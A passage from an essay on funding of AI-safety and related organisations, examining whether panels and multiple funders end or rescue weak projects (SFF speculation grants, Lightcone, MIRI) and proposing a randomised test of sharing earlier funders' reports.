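The same round provides some evidence that a panel can decline to add money to projects that individual judges have funded. For ten of the 88 recommendations, speculators had already given at least as much as the panel thought the project should receive, so the round added nothing. In seven of the ten, they had given more, by a total of $590,000. For example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 from speculators, but the panel recommended only $85,000. Speculators could keep funding such projects from their own budgets, but the panel's judgement gives them a reason to reconsider.

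About 30 of the round's roughly 120 proposals are missing from the published list. Some may have received speculation grants and then nothing from the panel. These would be the most useful cases for studying whether projects end when a panel disagrees with their first funder.

Other projects lost funding for reasons unrelated to their results, as when SFF withdrew its 2026 recommendation for John Wentworth. In a 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka said SFF had blocked speculation grants to about 25 advocacy organisations partway through the round. He guessed this held up between $3 million and $10 million. The decision helped persuade him to build Lightcone Commons. A second platform protects these organisations from one funder's policy, but it would also protect a failing organisation.

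The regrants to Lightcone Infrastructure are a clearer case of rescue, because Lightcone was struggling to get money from its usual funders. Whether the regrants corrected a mistake or delayed a sensible cut depends on how good Lightcone's work is, and the two groups of funders presumably disagreed about that.

Sometimes teams end their own projects, as the one writing drug-trial software with FTX money did. MIRI kept operating but moved away from technical research. Counting grants that weren't renewed would miss both cases, and counting closed organisations would miss MIRI.

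### A comparison that could settle it

None of these records can show whether having many funders ends weak projects sooner. A researcher who receives one grant and no more may have failed, finished the work, taken a job or never asked for a renewal. A researcher who switches funders may have lost the first funder's confidence, or that funder may have closed, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. Grant databases omit the rejections that would distinguish these cases.

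Funders could answer this question by pooling records of every request for renewed funding, the decision and its date, and whether the applicant found money elsewhere within a year. Independent specialists would grade what the first grant had achieved, without knowing who funded it or what happened next. Researchers could then compare how long weak projects lasted when they had one possible funder and when they had several. They would also have to count the good projects that ended, because a system could end weak projects quickly just by ending all projects quickly.

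Comparing projects that have one funder with projects that have several would be misleading, because good projects attract more funders. A better test would compare projects that narrowly won or lost a renewal from the same funder. If most of the narrow losers found money elsewhere, the other funders would be weakening the first funder's power to end projects. Later grades of the rescued projects would show whether the rescues had been worthwhile.

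A common application platform could test the effect of sharing earlier funders' factual reports. For a random half of the projects seeking renewal, evaluators would see the reports before deciding. For the other half, they would see only the application, with exceptions for misconduct or serious risk. If sharing lowered weak projects' chances of renewal from 57% to 36%, as in the example, the platform would need about 90 weak projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SFF's 2026 round had about 200 proposals of all kinds, so the experiment would probably take several rounds or several funders.
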